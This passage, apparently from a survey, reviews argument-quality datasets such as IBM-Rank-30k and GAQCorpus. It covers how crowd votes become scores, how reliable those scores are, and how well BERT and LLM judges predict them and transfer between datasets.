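Researchers at IBM replaced the fifteen dimensions with a single yes-or-no question. They asked ten or more people the question about each argument and turned the votes into a score. The two resulting datasets are far larger than the 2017 study's 304 posts. In both, the researchers scored every argument on its own, as a corpus builder would have to.

The question reflects what IBM wanted the scores for. Its Project Debater was a computer system that debated controversial topics with people, including a champion debater in a live debate. The system found arguments in existing text, built a speech from them and answered its opponent. A second project, Speech by Crowd, collected short arguments from a large audience and combined them into a single narrative, for instance to inform a public decision. When hundreds of people send in arguments for the same side, a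 program has to pick out the good ones.

### Arguments written to order

Toledo, Gretz and colleagues (2019), in *Automatic Argument Quality Assessment*, collected 6,257 arguments from debating club members and people who attended trials of Speech by Crowd. They wrote on 11 subjects, such as flu vaccination and doping in sport, after seeing an example by a professional debater. The interface accepted only arguments of 8 to 36 words.

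*A Large-scale Dataset for Argument Quality Ranking* (Gretz, Friedman and colleagues, 2019) presents 30,497 arguments on 71 topics, written by 280 contributors, most of them crowd workers. Each contributor wrote one argument for and one against a topic, in 35 to 210 characters, and was paid extra if raters later judged an argument good. The dataset is called IBM-ArgQ-Rank-30kArgs, or IBM-Rank-30k for short.

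These texts have little in common with crawled web pages. Nearly all are arguments, because the researchers asked for arguments, and each comes with a topic and a side. The IBM scheme therefore doesn't check whether a text is an argument, and someone applying it to crawled pages would have to add that check. The texts are also unusually clean. Toledo and colleagues searched for HTML tags, links, runs of punctuation and unrecognised words, and found none in 94.8% of the arguments they kept, compared with 62.4% of the debate-portal posts from which the 2017 study drew its sample.

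### "As is"

Raters had to disregard their own opinion of the topic and say whether they would advise a friend preparing a speech for or against it "to use this argument as is in the speech." The words "as is" make the test stricter because a rater can't mentally correct a spelling mistake or supply a missing step. Toledo and colleagues expected the wording to make raters favour concise phrasing and penalise typos, because the friend would have to read the argument aloud.

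For the first dataset, 15 to 17 people answered the question about each argument. For the second, ten people did, drawn from a group of 600 who had been reliable in earlier IBM tasks. To check that people were reading, the researchers asked which side an argument supported and removed anyone who failed too many of these checks. For the first dataset, they also removed people who said yes to at least 80% of the arguments, which left about 5,300 arguments with an average of 11.4 valid votes each.

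Three arguments from IBM-Rank-30k show what kind of writing scores well. "The interest rates are too high and trap people in debt" received a 1, the highest possible score, as a reason to ban payday loans. "I think the same as you, they should ban" received 0.09 on the same topic, and a badly misspelled sentence in favour of subsidising student loans received 0.05. The low scores are easy to understand, but the top-scoring argument is a single sentence with no figures or source, and it doesn't address the obvious objection that some borrowers have nowhere else to go. It would work well in a speech, but a rater using the 2017 taxonomy would probably give it the lowest mark for global sufficiency.

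### Turning votes into a score

The simplest score is the share of yes votes, which Toledo and colleagues used. Gretz and colleagues compared it with two methods that give more weight to reliable raters. For their weighted average, they first calculate each rater's reliability, which is that rater's mean kappa with all the other raters who judged at least 50 of the same arguments. The score of an argument is then:

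score = (sum of the reliabilities of the raters who said yes) / (sum of the reliabilities of all its raters)

Suppose four raters have reliabilities of 0.20, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05. If the first two say yes and the others say no, the share of yes votes is 0.50, but the average weighted by reliability is 0.35 / 0.50 = 0.70. Reliability here measures only agreement with other raters, so a careful rater with unusual standards counts for less.

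The other method uses MACE, which Wachsmuth and colleagues had used to combine their crowd ratings. MACE assumes that each argument has one true label, good or bad, and that a rater sometimes reports it and sometimes guesses. It estimates the labels and how reliable each rater is from the votes alone. MACE-P is the resulting probability that the argument is good.

MACE-P and the weighted average can give very different scores for the same votes. In a simplified case, ten raters are each right 70% of the time, and seven say yes. Three yes votes cancel out the three no votes. Each of the remaining four multiplies the odds that the argument is good by 0.7 / 0.3, so the odds reach about 30 to 1 and the probability about 0.97. The weighted average would be 0.70. This is why the histogram of MACE-P scores is U-shaped, with most arguments near 0 or 1. Weighted averages are most common near 1, because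 raters said yes more often than no, and their frequency falls almost linearly towards 0.

To compare MACE-P with the weighted average, Gretz and colleagues had seven people choose the better argument in each of 850 pairs that the two methods ranked in opposite orders. They set aside pairs on which fewer than 70% of the people agreed. In the rest, people sided with MACE-P 55% of the time. Both methods did better than the plain share of yes votes. Where the methods disagreed with that share, people sided with MACE-P 61% of the time and with the weighted average 59% of the time.

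The researchers also checked whether people were more likely to prefer the higher-scoring argument when the gap between the two scores was larger. They sampled 150 pairs for each gap size and again dropped the pairs without a clear winner.

| Gap between the two scores | People prefer the higher-scoring argument: weighted average | People prefer the higher-scoring argument: MACE-P |
|---|---|---|
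| Up to 0.25 | 66% | 64% |
| 0.25 to 0.50 | 74% | 77% |
| 0.50 to 0.75 | 90% | 81% |
| Over 0.75 | 100% | 88% |

The perfect result for the weighted average applies to less than 1% of pairs, because so few have a gap that large. The share is 19.5% for MACE-P, which pushes scores to the ends of the scale. When the gap is small, both methods are only moderately better than chance, even with the hardest pairs removed.

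Gretz and colleagues prefer the weighted average because it keeps a gradual scale. This would also suit a corpus builder, who could raise or lower a cut-off to keep fewer or more pages. On MACE-P, moving the cut-off between 0.3 and 0.7 would change little. *The Touché23-ValueEval Dataset for Identifying Human Values behind Arguments* (2023) set a small precedent for filtering by such votes when it took from IBM-Rank-30k only arguments that at least half of the crowd workers had judged good. That filter is lenient, since about three-quarters of the arguments would pass it if their number fell in a straight line as scores went from 1 to 0.

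### Why pairs produce more agreement

Toledo and colleagues also showed raters two arguments for the same side and asked which one most people would prefer. They collected judgements on 14,000 such pairs. The average kappa was 0.42, compared with 0.10 for the yes-or-no question about single arguments. Gretz and colleagues later obtained 0.12 for single arguments.

The raters of single arguments probably disagreed because they had different standards for saying yes, the same problem that Gienapp and colleagues saw in the 2017 ratings. Choosing between two arguments doesn't require such a standard. Carelessness alone doesn't explain the disagreement, because the raters agreed well about which side an argument supported, with a kappa of 0.69 in the first dataset and 0.83 in the second.

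However, the gap between 0.42 and 0.10 exaggerates the benefit of pairs. The researchers only paired arguments whose individual scores differed by at least 0.2, so most pairs had a likely winner. They also screened the raters of pairs with test questions about quality itself, at first using pairs with a score gap of at least 0.6, and discarded raters whose average kappa with others was below 0.15. Raters of single arguments were tested only on which side an argument supported. But the researchers also made the pairs harder to judge by requiring the two arguments to be within 20% of each other in length, which removed an easy clue.

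Individual scores and pairwise choices mostly agree. People preferred the argument with the higher individual score in 75% of pairs, and in 84.3% of pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.5. The pairwise choices were also consistent with each other, since 96.2% of the 892 sets of three arguments in which raters had judged every pair had no cycle (A beats B, B beats C and C beats A). New crowd ratings of 500 pairs, collected months later, correlated at 0.81 with the original ones, but these pairs all came from the set in which at least 70% of raters had agreed on a winner.

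Comparing arguments in pairs is difficult at scale because there are so many pairs. IBM-Rank-30k has 142 combinations of topic and side, with about 215 arguments in each, which makes roughly 3.3 million possible pairs. Rating each argument on its own takes 30,497 questions, each put to ten people. Researchers have started using LLM judges to make the comparisons, as in *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models*.

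### How much ten votes can tell us

Scores can be useful even when individual raters barely agree, because some of their differences cancel out in an average. The Spearman-Brown formula, from the theory of psychological testing, estimates how much this helps. If r is the reliability of one rater, the reliability of an average over k raters is:

R = (k × r) / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

R is the expected correlation between the average and a second average from k new raters. Neither IBM paper makes the calculation that follows. It is approximate because it treats kappa as the reliability of a single rater, which kappa does not exactly measure.

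With a kappa of 0.12 and five raters, the formula gives 0.60 / 1.48, or about 0.41. Gretz and colleagues split the ten votes on each argument into two groups of five and scored each group separately. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.42, almost exactly as predicted. The formula is less accurate on the first dataset, where a kappa of 0.10 with seven raters predicts 0.44, but Toledo and colleagues observed 0.53 between groups of at least seven. An error of about 0.1 is therefore possible.

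For all ten raters, the formula gives 0.58 starting from kappa and 0.59 starting from the observed 0.42. Reaching 0.80 would take about 30 raters per argument. They would have to be different people, because asking one LLM judge the same question 30 times would repeat its biases instead of cancelling them.

The reliability of the scores also limits how well any program can appear to perform. Even a program that perfectly predicted the average rating from an unlimited number of raters couldn't predict which ten people happened to vote, so its correlation with the ten-vote score would be at most the square root of 0.59, or about 0.77. The best model in the original study, a version of BERT trained on 49 topics and tested on 15 others, reached 0.52. Dividing 0.52 by 0.77 suggests that its correlation with the average rating from unlimited raters would be about 0.68.

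BERT's correlation rose to between 0.71 and 0.73 when Gretz and colleagues tested it only on the top and bottom tenths of the arguments. This suggests that a program could remove the worst texts much more reliably than it could rank the decent ones. It doesn't mean the model had become more accurate, because leaving out the middle of a scale raises almost any correlation.

### Which qualities the votes reflect

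A high score means that people would use an argument in a speech, but not why they liked it. Gretz and colleagues investigated this using the 2017 taxonomy. They divided the dataset into five equal groups by weighted average and sampled 100 arguments evenly across the groups. Three experienced annotators, who didn't know the scores, then rated these arguments from 1 to 3 on ten of the taxonomy's fifteen dimensions.

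On all ten dimensions, the top group had the highest average and the lower groups had lower averages than the middle ones. The largest differences between the top and bottom groups were in global relevance (0.72) and effectiveness (0.64), on a scale spanning only two points. Gretz and colleagues conclude that people mostly responded to how closely an argument related to the topic and how effectively its author put it. This makes sense, since the question was about a speech. However, each group had only about 20 arguments, and a halo effect like the one suspected in the 2017 ratings would also raise every dimension together. The bottom group may also include many texts like "I think the same as you", which would score badly on every dimension.

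The researchers left out appropriateness, arrangement, credibility, emotional appeal and reasonableness because they doubted that these would reveal much about their data. That is sensible for arguments this short, since a single sentence has almost nothing to arrange. But the study did not test whether usable arguments are also reasonable, and reasonableness and arrangement matter much more in an editorial or a long forum post. The annotators did rate global sufficiency, but a writer with 210 characters has hardly any room to answer an objection.

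Toledo and colleagues examined cases where their BERT model had confidently chosen the wrong argument in a pair. It tended to rank neat writing above a persuasive point. In one pair about fossil fuels, raters preferred an argument about acid rain that contained several typos, but the model chose a tidier one about opening the market to other kinds of energy. In another, the model chose an argument against compulsory flu vaccination that called people who died of the disease "the weakest link". Raters preferred the other argument, presumably because this one was so harsh. The researchers had designed the question to penalise typos, and the model seems to have given them too much weight. A classifier that filters web pages could make the same mistake on a much larger scale, discarding good reasoning by people who write poor English.

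### Length when length hardly varies

Length explained most of what a program could predict about the 2017 scores, but it explains little in IBM-Rank-30k. The number of characters in an argument has a correlation of only 0.21 with its weighted-average score, which accounts for about 4% of the variation. Gretz and colleagues conclude that length is not an indicator of quality.

That conclusion holds only within the length limits. The low correlation shows that people can judge something other than length when length hardly varies. The longest permitted argument is six times as long as the shortest, while web pages range from one line to the text of a book. Even if length doesn't sway raters when they compare single sentences, it may when they compare a paragraph with a 3,000-word essay.

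Toledo and colleagues matched the arguments in the first dataset's pairs by length, so a program that always picked the longer one was right only 55% of the time. On pairs from a debate portal without such matching, the same rule was right 76% of the time, close to BERT's 83%. Someone testing a scorer for web pages could likewise compare pages of similar length to see whether the scorer has learned anything besides length.

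### Newer models on the same arguments

More recent language models have not done well on IBM-Rank-30k unless researchers trained them for it. In *ArgInstruct*, Stahl, Ziegenbein and colleagues (2025) trained a nine-billion-parameter model on a wide range of argumentation tasks but kept IBM's scores out of the training. On the scale from 0 to 1, the model's predictions were off by 0.25 on average, compared with 0.13 for the best specialised system, which had trained on the dataset. If the scores do fall off in a straight line from 1 to 0, always guessing the average would give an error of about 0.20, so the general model probably did worse than that. Stahl and colleagues found the same pattern across the numerical rating tasks they had kept out of training. None of the models they prompted, including GPT-4o-mini, beat the average, and the researchers advise against using such models for these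 tasks.

Training a model on other quality ratings helps it predict IBM's scores only a little. In *Contextualizing Argument Quality Assessment with Relevant Knowledge* (2023), a model trained on GAQCorpus, a dataset of posts, answers and reviews, reached a correlation of 0.26 with IBM's weighted averages.

*ArgBench* (Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues, 2026) turned the scores into a simpler task by pairing each argument with another on the same topic and asking whether the first was better or worse. It measured performance with macro-F1, which averages a model's success on the two possible answers and is about 0.50 for random guessing. The paper reports individual results on this dataset for three open models, each with three prompt styles, ranging from 0.42 to 0.55. Llama-3.3-70B achieved the highest result when it reasoned step by step before answering.

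The task was harder than it looks, partly because the pairs could have nearly identical scores, and the table above shows how uncertain the order of such pairs is. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, the reliability estimate implies that even a perfect judge would match the order of the scores in only about 78% of pairs. A model with BERT's correlation of 0.52 would match it in about 67%. The prompt also asked which argument was better "in terms of quality", without mentioning a speech, so a defensible answer about quality might still have been marked wrong.

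Some of the failures were unrelated to the arguments. Across three ranking tasks, including this one, Mistral-22B answered "better" 89% of the time, and adding examples to the prompt raised this to 93%. Qwen3-32B often ran out of space before finishing its reasoning, in which case Ajjour and colleagues assigned it a random answer. All three models are well behind the strongest systems of 2026, so these results don't show what current models can do, but they are still a reason for builders to check an LLM judge for such problems before trusting its scores, for example by presenting the same pair in both orders.

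### One question about a whole speech

IBM has also used a single question for much longer texts. To evaluate Project Debater, its researchers had 15 people rate each speech from 1 to 5 on the statement "This speech is a good opening speech to support the topic". In *Debatable Intelligence*, Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues (2025) also had 23 language models rate 631 of these speeches, which averaged 614 words. Like an opinion article, a speech of this length contains several arguments, and the raters gave the whole text a single score, as in the 2017 study.

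Some models agreed with individual people about as well as people agreed with each other. Models with fewer than seven billion parameters did consistently worse. The speeches varied widely, which probably made them easier to rank than ordinary web pages. Expert human debaters gave 152 of them, and the rest came from automatic systems, including GPT-2, an early language model that produced fluent text with weak arguments.

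The stronger models ranked the speeches much as people did but gave lower scores, especially to the automatically generated ones. Qwen-72B gave human speeches an average of about 4, close to the human raters' average, but gave the GPT-2 speeches about 1.5, almost two points less than people did. A cut-off chosen from human ratings would therefore reject far more texts if applied to the model's scores.

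## GAQCorpus and its four scores for posts, answers and reviews

GAQCorpus, short for Grammarly Argument Quality Corpus, contains 5,285 English texts that people posted online for their own reasons: debate posts, answers to strangers' questions and restaurant reviews. Each text has four scores based on the 2017 taxonomy. Grammarly makes writing software, and the researchers hoped that separate scores would eventually give writers feedback on particular weaknesses. *Bridging Argument Quality and Deliberative Quality Annotations with Adapters* (Falk and Lapesa, 2023) reports that arguments average 109 tokens (roughly words and punctuation marks) in GAQCorpus and 18 in IBM-Rank-30k.

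Lily Ng, Anne Lauscher and two colleagues describe the rating task in *Creating a Domain-diverse Corpus for Theory-based Argument Quality Assessment*. In a companion paper, Lauscher and colleagues trained models on the scores and tested whether the models also work on IBM's arguments. Nobody had applied the taxonomy to so much ordinary web writing before, although the texts are only a paragraph or two long.

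### From fifteen ratings to four

After the 2017 crowd study, Wachsmuth and colleagues called for a simpler task. Ng and colleagues developed one over 14 pilot rounds with four raters who had advanced degrees in linguistics. The linguists found the fifteen dimensions hard to tell apart, so raters in the new task score only cogency, effectiveness, reasonableness and, last, overall quality. The eleven sub-dimensions became yes-or-no questions that appear on the rater's screen as reminders. The table gives the version for debate posts, slightly reworded.

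| Score | Sub-dimension | Guiding question |
|---|---|---|
| **Cogency** | Local acceptability | Are the justifications acceptable or believable? |
| | Local relevance | Are they relevant to the author's point? |
| | Local sufficiency | Do they give enough support for a conclusion? |
| **Effectiveness** | Credibility | Is the author qualified to make this argument? |
| | Emotional appeal | Does it stir feelings that make the audience likelier to agree? |
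| | Clarity | Does the language make the author's position easy to understand? |
| | Appropriateness | Do the argument and its delivery suit an online forum? |
| | Arrangement | Does the author present the argument in a sensible order? |
| **Reasonableness** | Global acceptability | Would the target audience accept the argument and the way the author states it? |
| | Global relevance | Does it help to resolve the issue? |
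| | Global sufficiency | Does it address counterarguments and rebut them adequately? |

Some of the questions differ from the 2017 taxonomy's definitions. In the taxonomy, credibility depends on how the author comes across in the text. Under the new question, raters judge whether the author is qualified, which they can seldom tell from an anonymous post. The question about rebuttals is no longer limited to objections that the author could have anticipated, so a strict rater can always think of another objection. The appropriateness question specifies an online forum, so anyone scoring other kinds of page would have to rewrite it, because a joke that suits a forum may not suit a medical leaflet.

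Raters saw the questions but did not answer them. In the pilots, this made the task feel easier and left agreement unchanged. GAQCorpus therefore has no data on the sub-dimensions. If a post scores 2 for cogency, the corpus does not record whether its premises were unbelievable, irrelevant or too few. A corpus builder who wanted to filter on sufficiency alone would have no labels to train on.

Each score runs from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high), with a "cannot judge" option. The linguists had found the steps on the 2017 study's three-point scale too far apart. Ng and colleagues tried both scales and found that the five-point scale did not reduce agreement.

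### Finding texts that argue, and a claim for each

Raters scored a text only if they had first judged it argumentative. For the answers, which came from Yahoo Answers, the researchers did much of this sorting beforehand. They picked three categories that often covered controversial topics and had ten people judge 100 question-and-answer pairs from each. By majority vote, 70% of the pairs in Law & Ethics were argumentative, compared with 40% in Sociology and 34% in a general category on society and culture. They therefore used only Law & Ethics, and kept only answers that a majority of ten raters had judged argumentative. A random sample of web pages would probably contain a smaller share of arguments than any of the three categories, because the researchers chose them for being controversial.

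Ng and colleagues also had to decide what counts as an argument in each genre. Many people in Law & Ethics ask for legal advice, and the linguists were unsure how to treat the replies. The researchers decided to count advice as an argument if the author gives reasons for it. This rule would be useful on a wider crawl, where a lot of text tells readers what to do.

A rater can judge whether premises support a conclusion only after identifying the conclusion, and web texts often leave it out. GAQCorpus supplies one from the page around the text:

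| Genre | Texts | What raters judged the text against |
|---|---|---|
| Debate posts | 2,100 | The title and, where the site records one, the author's stance |
| Answers | 2,085 | How well the answer addresses the question |
| Restaurant reviews | 1,100 | How well the review supports its star rating |

Nearly two-thirds of the debate posts come from Change My View, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion in the title and invite others to change their minds. The rest come from the debate site ConvinceMe. The researchers took only opening posts from Change My View and first responses from ConvinceMe, so that raters wouldn't need to read a whole thread.

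Reviews needed the most adaptation. Someone who gives a restaurant five stars on Yelp rarely writes that it is excellent, so the star rating serves as the claim. Ng and colleagues also had to define a counterargument in a review. They accepted replies to other reviewers, such as a defence of a pizza crust that everyone else calls too thin. They also accepted answers to points that might discredit the rating, and good points in a bad review or bad points in a good one. By this definition, a reviewer who gives a Chinese restaurant five stars but wishes it had better loose-leaf tea has addressed a counterargument.

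This depends on information that forums and review sites store in a fixed place. If a crawler saves a review's text but not its star rating, a rater has to infer the claim from the text. The rater may then choose whichever claim the reasons support best, which would make weak arguments look stronger.

Lauscher and colleagues say they kept texts of 70 to 200 words, but Ng and colleagues give the length limit as 70 to 200 characters. Five of the texts they print run from 80 to 117 words, or several hundred characters each, so the limit must be in words. Falk and Lapesa's average of 109 tokens also fits only a limit in words.

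### Agreement on old posts and new ones

Ng and colleagues first tested the simpler task on 200 of the 304 posts from the 2017 study. They collected ten crowd ratings for each post and returned to a three-point scale so that they could compare the results with the original experts' scores. The crowd's averages agreed with those scores at an alpha of 0.46 for cogency, 0.48 for effectiveness, 0.48 for reasonableness and 0.55 for overall quality. In the original crowd study, the four figures ranged from 0.13 to 0.43. Both GAQCorpus papers list the 0.13 under reasonableness, but it was the original study's figure for effectiveness, so the papers probably swapped two columns.

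The improvement is real but hard to attribute to any one change, because the rerun changed the number of ratings, the wording and the crowd at once. Even the best figure, 0.55, is below the usual minimum of 0.67.

Agreement on the new texts varied widely between genres. The table shows how well the linguists agreed with one another in pilot rounds of 50 to 150 texts, and how well their average scores agreed with the crowd's on the texts that both groups rated.

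| Genre | Comparison | Cogency | Effectiveness | Reasonableness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate posts | Among linguists | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| | Linguists and crowd | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Answers | Among linguists | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| | Linguists and crowd | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| Reviews | Among linguists | 0.41 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.34 |
| | Linguists and crowd | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.33 |

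Average scores should agree better than individual raters' scores, and for the answers they did. For the debate posts, the linguists' and the crowd's averages agreed less well on overall quality than individual linguists had in the pilots. The comparison is rough because the pilots used other texts and the guidelines were still changing, but it suggests that the linguists and the crowd applied different standards to debate posts. If so, hiring more raters would not resolve the disagreement.

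Agreement was lowest on debate posts, which is odd because the taxonomy had already been tested on debate posts, and the same simplified task reached 0.55 on those. Ng and colleagues suggest that the 2017 texts were simpler because they were single arguments and often single sentences, but the two posts about plastic bottles are much longer. The 2017 study also deliberately mixed top-ranked posts with others, and it is easier to agree about texts that differ widely in quality. The raters may also have improved with practice, since they scored the debate posts first, then the answers, then the reviews.

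The crowd also barely distinguished the four scores. On debate posts, its scores for the different dimensions correlate at between 0.83 and 0.96, so they seem to reflect one overall impression more than four separate judgements. The linguists used more of the scale and separated the dimensions better. Their ratings are the better choice for anyone who wants four distinct scores, but 1,426 of the texts have scores from only one linguist, and most of the ratings in the corpus come from the crowd. Romberg and colleagues report that the crowd was 24 people. If they shared the work equally, each rated about 1,400 texts, so the habits of a few people could strongly influence the scores.

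### When raters read different arguments

The pilots included the possibly ironic forum post about censorship on which three linguists disagreed widely. It responds to a report that Iran was considering making blogging a capital crime, and the site lists its author as defending a government's right to censor speech. The author explains that their government doesn't allow free speech, "so I have to argue for this side". They add that free speech is bad because people might then challenge "Our Leader", and that there would be no need for firing squads if everyone believed what the leader told them.

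Ng and colleagues point to signs of irony in the post, including the capital letters, a hesitant "um" and the apology at the start. The first linguist noticed no irony and found the post very ineffective, while the second thought the irony made it highly effective, but both gave it a 4 for cogency. The third gave it a 2 on every score.

| Rater | Cogency | Effectiveness | Reasonableness | Overall |
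|---|---|---|---|---|
| First linguist | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Second linguist | 4 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Third linguist | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The mean effectiveness score is 2.7, close to the middle of the scale, which is too high for a failed defence of censorship and too low for a successful satire of it. The raters disagreed about what the author was trying to prove, and the recorded stance made this harder to work out because it is probably the opposite of what the author believes. Better definitions of effectiveness would not resolve this disagreement. A rubric could include a step where the judge writes down the author's conclusion before scoring, which would at least show when two scores refer to different arguments.

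The linguists also disagreed about how to score arguments on trivial topics. When users debated whether Batman is superior to Superman, some linguists gave lower scores because the question was hardly worth arguing about, while others gave higher scores because they thought it was difficult to write a serious argument on such a topic. Web pages vary widely in seriousness, so a rubric for them would need an instruction on how to score trivial topics.

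The lowest-scoring examples suggest that style can affect the score for logic. A two-star review of a burger restaurant received 1.0 on all four scores. It is one long sentence without punctuation, mostly complaining that the drive-through confuses people new to the area. Ng and colleagues say that this personal experience contributes nothing to a discussion of the business. But a confusing drive-through is a fair reason to take stars off a fast-food restaurant, so the raters may have marked down the reasoning because the prose was hard to read.

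Another example is an answer to someone who asked whether a company must send a certified letter before it can have them arrested over a bounced cheque. The reply jokes about cheques printed on rubber, accuses the person of fraud and never says whether the letter is required. It scored 2.0 overall, although the researchers took only answers that the site had marked "best answer". Such marks are easy to collect from a crawl, but at least in this case the mark was a poor guide to quality.

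### Longer texts still score higher

Lauscher and colleagues tested whether a program could learn the four scores, using texts that both the linguists and the crowd had rated. The table compares the length baseline with BERT, which they trained separately for each score and genre.

| Score | Answers: length | Answers: BERT | Debate posts: length | Debate posts: BERT | Reviews: length | Reviews: BERT |
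|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cogency | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.55 |
| Effectiveness | 0.39 | 0.61 | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.56 |
| Reasonableness | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.61 |
| Overall | 0.41 | 0.65 | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.61 |

Lauscher and colleagues describe the length bias as slight and say that BERT beats the baseline by a large margin in all cases, but the margin is large only for answers and reviews. On debate posts, BERT's correlation is 0.07 higher for cogency and 0.04 higher for reasonableness. Based on the squared correlations for overall quality, length accounts for about 16% of the variation in the answers' scores and BERT for about 43%, compared with 18% and 26% for debate posts.

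The length baseline is more worrying than it looks, because the longest texts are only about three times as long as the shortest, and such a narrow range should have weakened the correlation between length and score. In IBM-Rank-30k, which allows a wider range, the correlation was only 0.21. Toledo and colleagues had capped the length of their arguments partly to reduce length bias, but conceded that a program trained on them might never learn to handle long arguments. Wachsmuth and Werner similarly object that a 36-word limit prevents deeper reasoning. Texts of 100 words allow more reasoning, but length also matters more to their scores.

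The study also tested a simpler model based only on which words a text contains, much like the fastest corpus filters. It scored between 0.12 and 0.27 on debate posts, well below the length baseline, and between 0.34 and 0.46 on answers and reviews, perhaps because vocabulary is a better indicator of quality there. A fast filter of this kind would probably detect little of what people recognised as good argument in the debate posts.

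Training on all three genres together improved the best result in 11 of 12 cases, by up to 0.05, even though two of the three genres differed from the one being tested. Combining genres in training therefore seems safe when they include the genre to be scored.

### Between GAQCorpus and IBM's arguments

A corpus builder would use a scorer on texts unlike its training data, so it matters how well these models transfer between datasets. Lauscher and colleagues tested transfer between GAQCorpus and IBM-Rank-30k in both directions, without further training. They first used the GAQCorpus models to score IBM-Rank-30k and compared the results with IBM's weighted averages.

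| Trained on | Overall | Cogency | Effectiveness | Reasonableness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three genres | 0.313 | 0.311 | 0.313 | 0.304 |
| Answers | 0.258 | 0.269 | 0.262 | 0.262 |
| Debate posts | 0.336 | 0.331 | 0.336 | 0.333 |
| Reviews | 0.150 | 0.139 | 0.152 | 0.149 |

A BERT model trained on IBM's own data reached a correlation of 0.49 in the same test, and the model trained on all three GAQCorpus genres scored about a third lower. Of the GAQCorpus models, the one trained only on debate posts did best. IBM's arguments are closest to debate posts, and training on reviews seems to have helped little in scoring them.

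The table gives almost no support for the conclusion Lauscher and colleagues draw from it, that IBM's votes mostly capture effectiveness. Gretz and colleagues had suspected the same from their sample of 100 arguments. For the model trained on all genres, effectiveness ties with overall quality and leads cogency by 0.002. For the model trained on answers, cogency has the highest correlation. If topics are of average size, the test set has about 6,400 arguments, which gives each correlation a standard error of about 0.01.

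The experiment could hardly have separated the dimensions, because a single model predicts all four scores and learned them mainly from crowd annotators whose four scores were nearly the same. Its four predictions must be nearly the same too, so they will correlate about equally with any other measure.

The reverse experiment is better evidence. A model trained on IBM's arguments gave each GAQCorpus text one score, which the researchers compared with the four human scores. The last column shows the length baseline for effectiveness.

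| Genre scored | Overall | Cogency | Effectiveness | Reasonableness | Length and effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.39 |
| Debate posts | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Reviews | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.37 |

Effectiveness ranks first in all three genres, and on debate posts it leads cogency by 0.10. Its lead on reviews is based on only 100 texts, but it is plausible because effectiveness also ranks first in the other two genres.

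However, the IBM model did worse than counting characters in 11 of the 12 combinations of genre and score. The exception was the effectiveness of answers, where it scored 0.43 against 0.39. Training on 30,000 single sentences evidently did little to prepare it for scoring paragraphs. Lauscher and colleagues report both sets of figures but do not compare them.

They also tried training a model first on IBM's arguments and then on GAQCorpus. This raised the correlation for effectiveness from 0.67 to 0.68 on answers and from 0.58 to 0.59 on debate posts, but lowered almost all the other correlations. They count the gain as a benefit of combining the two approaches, although their model for effectiveness alone, trained on all three genres without IBM data, had already reached 0.69 and 0.60.

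Later work found transfer even harder. *Contextualizing Argument Quality Assessment with Relevant Knowledge* supplemented each argument with text written by GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model from 2022. This text included feedback on the argument, its unstated assumptions, another argument of similar quality and a counterargument. With all four additions, the model's correlation with GAQCorpus scores rose to between 0.44 and 0.48 on the three main dimensions. Plain BERT reached only 0.28 to 0.34 in this study, far below the results of Lauscher and colleagues and no better than their length baseline. The study reports no length baseline, so it is unclear how much of the higher correlation is due to length.

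On IBM-Rank-30k, the models trained on GAQCorpus reached about 0.16 to 0.18 without the extra text and up to 0.29 with feedback. GPT-3.5 itself reached 0.28 with only definitions of the dimensions and no training on either dataset. Its feedback was sometimes wrong. For an argument that libertarianism justifies greed, GPT-3.5 misidentified the author as a supporter and suggested giving examples of how libertarianism benefits society. The trained model's score for the argument still moved closer to the human score, which suggests that something other than the substance of the criticism caused the change.

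### Does the kind of text matter more than the definition?

Fromm, Berrendorf and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Holistic View on Argument Quality Prediction*, ran the same kind of test on four other datasets. UKPConvArg, the source of the posts in the 2017 study, contains 1,052 debate-portal posts ranked by convincingness. SwanRank contains about 5,400 sentences from online debates, which crowd workers scored for how easy they were to interpret. The other two datasets are IBM's. The researchers trained BERT on each dataset and tested it on all four, using topics absent from the training data.

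| Trained on | Tested on UKPConvArg | Tested on SwanRank | Tested on IBM's first dataset | Tested on IBM-Rank-30k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UKPConvArg | 0.19 | 0.43 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| SwanRank | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| IBM's first dataset | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| IBM-Rank-30k | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| The three other datasets | 0.23 | 0.49 | 0.38 | 0.47 |

UKPConvArg rates how convincing an argument is, while SwanRank rates how easy it is to interpret. Yet a model trained on about a thousand UKPConvArg posts predicted SwanRank's scores at 0.43, better than one trained on five times as many of IBM's arguments. UKPConvArg and SwanRank both come from online arguments between strangers, while IBM's contributors wrote theirs on request. Fromm and colleagues conclude that using similar kinds of text matters more than using similar definitions of quality, and they recommend pooling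 all available datasets.

For a corpus builder, this would mean that a rubric's exact wording matters less than collecting scores for the kinds of page in the crawl. The evidence is weaker than the recommendation suggests, though. When the researchers held out IBM-Rank-30k, the training data still included IBM's first dataset, with the same question and similar writing. Leaving out both would have better imitated an unfamiliar web page. In the full results, the model that had never seen SwanRank also predicted its scores better (0.49) than three pooled models trained on it (0.42 to 0.46), so differences of a few hundredths in this table may not mean much.

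Definitions may also seem to matter so little because models pick up something that all the raters liked, such as fluent writing, and miss what distinguishes one definition from another. Nguyen (2023) tested whether models learn that distinction in *The generalizability of argument quality dimensions in NLP models*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology. If models learned a dimension such as sufficiency or effectiveness, they should do better on other datasets labelled for the same dimension than on datasets labelled for a different one. Nguyen found no large difference.

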